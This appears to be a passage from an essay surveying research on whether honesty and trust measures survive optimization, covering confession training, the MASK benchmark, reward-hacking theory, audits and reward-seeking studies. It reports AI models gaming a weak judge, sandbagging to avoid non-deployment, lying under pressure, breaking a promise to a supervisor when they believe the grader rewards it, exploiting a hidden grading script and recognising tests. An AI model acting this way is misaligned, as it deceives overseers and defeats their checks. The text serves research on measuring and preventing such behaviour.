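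The most interesting experiment deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate over time, until the model admitted almost every failure.

Confessing may be an easier way for a model to earn reward than lying about having cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task on which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so training will favor the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the exact line where it did so, which the judge can easily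 verify, so an honest confession should succeed more often.

The argument is much weaker when misbehavior is subtle. Suppose a judge would notice a concealed flaw 2% of the time but would misunderstand a long, complicated admission of it 10% of the time. A model would then get full marks 98% of the time by hiding the flaw and 90% of the time by admitting it, so training would favor a confession that mentions a few trivial faults and omits the serious one. A wrong word count is about the easiest failure to verify, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtle misbehavior. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept and says it reveals bad behavior without preventing it.

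The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective. Confessions got worse, however, in a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model had a reason to sandbag because the instructions said that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, it more often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying why. Barak and colleagues regard most of these confessions as borderline cases, but a developer would most want to know the motive. They also acknowledge that a model may confess honestly when asked about a problem but never mention one that nobody thought to ask about.

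Models' self-reports can be unreliable without special training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models abstract descriptions of situations and asked how they would behave. The answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did, and they understated harmful behavior. Predicting behavior from an abstract description is harder than reporting on an answer the model has just written, which may be one reason confessions do better.

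*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the situation confessions are meant for. It examined agents from 44 model versions on tasks with faulty tests that conflicted with the instructions. About 83% of the agents that did not cheat mentioned the conflict in their final reports, compared with about 51% of those that cheated, the group whose disclosure developers most need. By a cruder keyword count, the share of non-cheating agents that mentioned the conflict rose from 54.6% among versions released before July 2026 to 87.2% among later ones.

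Rewarding admissions could also produce false ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 admitted to traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5–20% of relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been accurate, since language models do invent citations without being trained to. Still, developers should inspect an answer after a confession rather than take the confession as proof that something is wrong.

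Confession training adjusts the same network that writes the main answers, so in theory it could make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting honest reporting in an add-on that developers switch off during ordinary use. Developers can also reward good conduct in the main answer. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report that training on realistic scenarios that call for beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests of aligned behavior, including in areas the training had not covered.

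Training a model against a lie detector can lead it either to be honest or to evade the detector (*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, 2025).

### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

Calibration rewards and factuality scores compare a model's statements with the facts, so they can't show whether the model says what it believes. The *MASK* benchmark tests this by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was about 11%. Suppose a model consistently says 13% when asked neutrally, but says 11% when a prompt tells it to make the economy look good. The second answer is accurate, but *MASK* would count it as a lie because it contradicts what the model appears to believe.

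| What the model says under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | No | Yes |
| 11% | Yes | No |
| 8% | No | No |

A reward for accuracy would favor the second answer, even though the model adjusted its figure to please someone and was accurate only by chance. It would have said 8% just as readily if the prompt had contained more pressure.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts give the model a role in which a well-known fact is inconvenient, or tell it something privately and encourage it to tell the user otherwise. Others ask it to defend a falsehood it has already stated, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. The last two are debatable tests of honesty, because a user who asks for a false text knows that it is false, so the model is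 not deceiving him, though it may be helping him deceive others.

When Ren and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2025, models under pressure lied in 20–60% of cases. Telling the models to always be honest improved their scores by about 12%, and altering their internal activity improved them by about 14% in some cases, but neither method came close to eliminating lies.

Newer models may score high partly because the test is old. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, says people wrote the prompts to catch out 2024 models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pressure that worked on those models may be too crude for current ones. A model that recognizes a test could also behave better than it would with a real user. Developers could have trained on the thousand scenarios that are public, though keeping the rest private guards against this.

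The scoring matters more if developers start to train on it. It does not penalize evasion, so a reward based on it would have the same flaw as the reward that taught the legal model never to commit itself. Giving 1 point for an honest statement, 0 for an evasion and −1 for a lie would reward honesty over evasion, but it would also penalize a model for withholding something it has good reason to keep private.

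## Whether any measure of trust or truth can withstand optimization

Accuracy tests reward guessing, and a benchmark that counts only lies rewards evasion. A pessimist could generalize from such cases:

1. Every measure of trust or truth is imperfect.
2. Optimizing an imperfect measure exposes its flaws.
3. Stronger optimizers exploit more of those flaws.
4. So no measure of trust or truth survives sustained optimization.

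All three premises contain some truth, but none holds without exceptions.

### How perfect a measure has to be

An essay on management, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, argues that Goodhart's law applies only when one quantity stands in for another. A vaccination program that wants fewer smallpox cases can count smallpox cases, and making the count a target doesn't turn it into a measure of something else. One reader replied that officials can count only the cases doctors detect and report, and could lower that number by testing less.

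By this reasoning, a survey of trust measures trust fairly directly. It becomes a proxy when a platform uses it to find trustworthy sources. Some tests of truth are also fairly direct, such as waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, but they cover few of the claims people argue about.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked how closely a proxy must match the true goal before optimizing it is completely safe. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

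$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals of the two rewards. If one reward is the proxy and the other is the true goal, switching between these policies can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms together.

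Unhackable proxies become much rarer once a policy can mix its options at random, as language models do when they generate answers. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, "I don't know" is worth 0.5 and a wrong answer is worth 0, but the test gives points only for right answers:

| Policy | True value | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0 |
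| Always answers wrongly | 0 | 0 |
| Answers correctly 20% of the time and wrongly 80% of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With only the first three policies, the test is unhackable. It gives abstaining and being wrong the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Adding the mixed policy makes the test hackable, because that policy scores higher than abstaining but is worth less. Giving 0.45 points for "I don't know" would not be enough, since a model that is right 47% of the time would still score higher than one that abstains. Only 0.5 points would work, and that would make the proxy the same as the true goal.

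Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general for the finite environments they studied. If policies can vary their probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same is true even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some imperfect proxy is useful and unhackable.

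The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it counts even tiny ranking mistakes. One model might answer 90% of questions correctly and abstain on the rest, while another answers 92% correctly and the rest wrongly. The test scores the second higher, although it is worth 0.92 and the first is worth 0.95. The test is therefore hackable, but the loss is small. A model that could learn every answer would get the highest score and the highest value. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

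*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, in which reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under some baseline policy, which for a self-driving car could be typical human driving. By this standard, the accuracy test is safe for a model that can learn every answer, but unsafe for questions on which the model's best guess is right only 20% of the time. Guessing on those questions has an expected true reward of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a baseline that abstains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward functions meet the looser standard. No imperfect proxy could meet the strict standard if policies can mix freely.

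### Whether optimization finds the flaws

Training can reinforce a bad habit only if the model sometimes shows it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that can be read off an answer, such as agreeing with the user, its average level $T$ changes in one training step by

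$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where $s$ is the amount of the trait in an answer and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user and a step makes each of them 10% more likely. The covariance is 0.03, and the share rises to 33%. If no answer shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

So the second premise fails when a flaw goes undiscovered. That is little reassurance in a long training run, which samples so many answers that rare tricks eventually turn up, or on a platform where people look for flaws on purpose.

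The same equation shows that training on a measure can produce bad habits even when the measure isn't flawed. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. They measured how easily wrong suggestions swayed the model on 512 other questions. The equation closely predicted how this susceptibility changed during training.

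The reward measured correctness perfectly, but if suggestions are usually right, following them usually gives the correct answer. Training can then reinforce deference along with arithmetic. Repairing the score wouldn't help, because the problem is the choice of training questions. A developer would have to include more questions with wrong suggestions or measure deference separately.

### Models that side with their grader

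The third premise is the most worrying for AI. A weak model might learn separate tricks for separate tests, but a stronger one could learn to work out what any grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend.

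The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers considered the model more reward-seeking the more the two copies' behavior differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

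In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by using it. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewarded honesty |
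|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the other version's on what it believed the grader wanted, and it might not last where the model expected no grading. A developer who saw only the 9% might miss this and conclude that the late version was the more honest of the two. Good scores on honesty tests are weak evidence that a model like this is honest. Penalizing its lies might not solve the problem, because it could learn which lies graders notice.

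Averaged over 14 tests, the trend also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, though its strength varied between tests. To check their method, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 differs from the model in the original study in too many ways to show why, but the result is a reason not to assume that training on scores inevitably produces reward-seeking.

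Varied training may encourage a habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut. Training would reinforce each shortcut on only one kind of task, but it could reinforce the habit on all 100. *Physics of RL* shows in a mathematical toy model that adding more kinds of task eventually makes the habit dominant, even if it was rare at the start, as long as it gives some advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

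If varied training encourages reward-seeking, developers would have a problem, because broader training is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick. But *Physics of RL* relies on assumptions it calls unrealistic, such as that getting better at a task doesn't make a model better at pleasing graders. Readers pointed out that thinking about the grader may have a downside, and that useful skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks. Varied training should therefore favor general habits, including good ones, and which ones prevail depends on how much reward each earns.

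A companion post by the same researchers, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), advises developers to look for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting for a finished model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that related motives may be at least as plausible as reward-seeking, so a test for reward-seeking alone could miss them.

### Optimizing less

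The pessimistic conclusion applies to sustained optimization, but developers can stop early. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the policies a system can adopt or how hard it optimizes. The alternatives they list include quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one.

Suppose that one draft answer in 1,000 contains an invented source that wrongly earns it the top score. A system that writes 10,000 drafts and takes the best will almost certainly choose one of these. A system that chooses at random from the top tenth will do so only 1% of the time, because this method makes any kind of draft at most ten times as likely to be chosen. It also improves the average score less. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 is typically about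 3.9 above it.

The protection is therefore strongest against rare flaws. If a tenth of all drafts contained a convincing error, even this cautious system could end up choosing only those drafts. A company that limits itself may also lose customers to one that doesn't, as with sycophancy.

### Keeping a measure out of training

A developer can also train on one measure and keep another as a check. As the GPT-4o update showed, the check has to measure something different from the reward.

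A held-out test becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions are equally truthful and the test measures each with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the version with the best score will seem about 3.7 points more truthful than it is. With 200 versions, the overestimate rises to about 5.5 points. This error from luck is limited, and testing the selected version on new questions removes it. New questions would not help, though, if that version had learned to recognize tests.

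Training can also weaken a check that is not part of the reward. Many developers read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, to see whether it is cheating. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied why this text sometimes becomes strange or seemingly meaningless. He proved that reinforcement learning on checkable answers allows the language to drift without limit, but fine-tuning on examples does not. In his experiments, drift appeared when models learned to solve new kinds of problems, not when training drew out abilities they already had.

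Koller also proved that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. He inferred that the most advanced models can't become easier to monitor without performing worse. That conclusion seems too strong, because readable reasoning can still be misleading and another AI model might be able to interpret strange text. A developer might also accept a small loss of performance for reasoning that people can read.

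### Audits and the price of a falsehood

Nobody can check every statement, but a random audit can make lying unprofitable. Suppose an auditor checks a share $a$ of statements and catches every falsehood among them. An undetected falsehood gains its author $g$ compared with telling the truth, and a detected one costs a penalty $P$. Truthfulness pays when

$$aP > (1-a)g.$$

If the auditor checks 5% of statements and $g = 1$, then $0.05P$ must exceed 0.95, so the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain.

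| Share of statements checked | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 20% | More than 4 |
| 5% | More than 19 |
| 1% | More than 99 |

Unlike a trust rating, an audit doesn't depend on whether a falsehood sounds convincing, as long as the auditor can establish the facts. An auditor who misses half of the falsehoods they check effectively halves the audit rate, so at a nominal audit rate of 5% the penalty must exceed 39.

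False alarms are harder to fix. Suppose the auditor catches 90% of the falsehoods he checks but also flags 5% of the true statements as false. The penalty must then exceed about 22.5 times the gain from a single falsehood, and an honest publisher who makes 1,000 statements can expect to lose 56 times that gain. Honest publishers would need a way to appeal, or they might stop making any claim that an auditor could misjudge.

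A penalty also works only if the author has enough to lose. If a new account is worth four times what its owner would gain from one falsehood, the owner can abandon it to avoid any larger penalty, so the platform would have to check more than 20% of the owner's statements to deter lying. Authors have more to lose if the platform requires a deposit or gives more reach to accounts with a long record. AI developers don't have this problem, because they can set any penalty in training. But a large penalty combined with false alarms could teach a model to say as little as possible.

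Reward-seeking models would be harder to audit. Suppose 5% of a model's statements are audited, and the model recognizes 80% of those audits and tells the truth in them. Then only 1% of its statements are audited without its recognizing the audit, while 95% are not audited at all. To deter lying in these remaining cases, the penalty must exceed 95 times the gain from a lie, rather than 19 times if the model recognized no audits. If the model recognizes every audit, no penalty is large enough.

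Tying rewards to outcomes that are hard to fake avoids some of this. A forecaster can't change whether it rains tomorrow, and a programmer can't easily make a faulty program pass thousands of varied tests. Outcomes work best when the person being judged doesn't also record them. One reader of the management essay noted that a central bank should answer for inflation but shouldn't compile the statistics on it. Many outcomes arrive too late to guide a news feed, though, and some claims never have a clear outcome.

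### Secret measures and multiple scores

Keeping a measure secret makes it harder to optimize for, but capable AI models look for clues. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a version of o3 added unrelated code because a hidden grading script in its workspace checked for it. Some models also recognized the researchers' tests and changed their answers to suit the tests.

A secret standard can produce bad behavior that it was not meant to reward, because a model may guess wrong about what the standard is. OpenAI describes a model that may recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards following them. Honest publishers also can't tell what to improve when the standard is secret.

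Examination boards publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret. A platform could likewise publish its accuracy standard, audit rate and penalties, but not which articles it will check. The audit condition still holds if everybody knows $a$, as long as nobody can tell which statements are in the sample.

The same reasoning applies to using several scores. Suppose four checks each miss half of all falsehoods. If they miss them independently, only about 6% of falsehoods pass all four, but if they all miss the same ones, half pass, as with a single check. So combining a fact-check, a hidden test and a later outcome is better than combining four slightly different surveys of readers' trust.

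More checks also reject more honest work. If each check wrongly fails 5% of true statements, a rule that requires passing all four will reject about 19% of them. To avoid this, the management essay suggests using overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and letting a bad result trigger an investigation instead of an automatic punishment. The essay describes even this as second best. It argues that managers need indirect measures because they don't trust the people they manage, and that they should try to build enough trust to judge them by results alone. A manager might build that trust with a small team, but a platform can't build it with thousands of anonymous accounts.

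### Remedies tested under pressure

A measure or training method that works at first may fail under adversarial pressure. OpenAI reports that the benefits of training for traits such as honesty persisted under such pressure. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tried to reproduce this result with open models, since OpenAI had not released its training data.

Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts at every step, or about 51,000 answers. The model improved on subjects outside its training and on separate alignment tests, and it became more resistant to prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona. Two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough for these models, or that the models had less room to improve.

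This is encouraging, but hostile prompts are a milder test than further training. A harder test would be to train the improved model for months on tasks that reward dishonesty, and periodically check its honesty with questions not used in training. Wolf and colleagues' simulation of repeated RLHF came closer to testing continued pressure, and some overoptimization remained.

### Scores that change what they measure

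Measuring trust poses a further problem, even if nobody cheats. Publishing a trust score can change whom people trust, and the next survey will then partly measure the effect of the last one. An estimate of whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon doesn't have this problem, because publishing it doesn't change what an astronaut can see.

How much harm this does depends on what else readers know. Suppose readers would rate a news source 50 from their own experience, but an error gives it a published score of 70. If they weigh the score and their experience equally, they will next rate it 60. If the platform publishes each new rating, the next two will be 55 and 52.5, and the error will gradually disappear. Readers with no experience of the source can only repeat the 70, so every new survey will seem to confirm it. The error is therefore most likely to last for obscure sources and for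 claims that readers can't check, where they need the score most.

A score can also change whether a source deserves trust. If an honest local paper gets a low rating because few people know it, the paper may lose readers and income and have to lay off its fact-checkers. Its reporting then gets worse, and the low rating becomes accurate. Researchers who compared ratings with errors at that point would conclude that the rating had worked.

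A platform could measure part of this effect by hiding the scores from a random group of readers and surveying them separately. If their ratings drifted from everyone else's, the published scores would be influencing the answers. The platform could base its ranking on the ratings from the group that hadn't seen the scores. These readers would still hear about the scores from friends and the press, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. This method also couldn't protect the local paper, because its income depends on the readers who do see its score.
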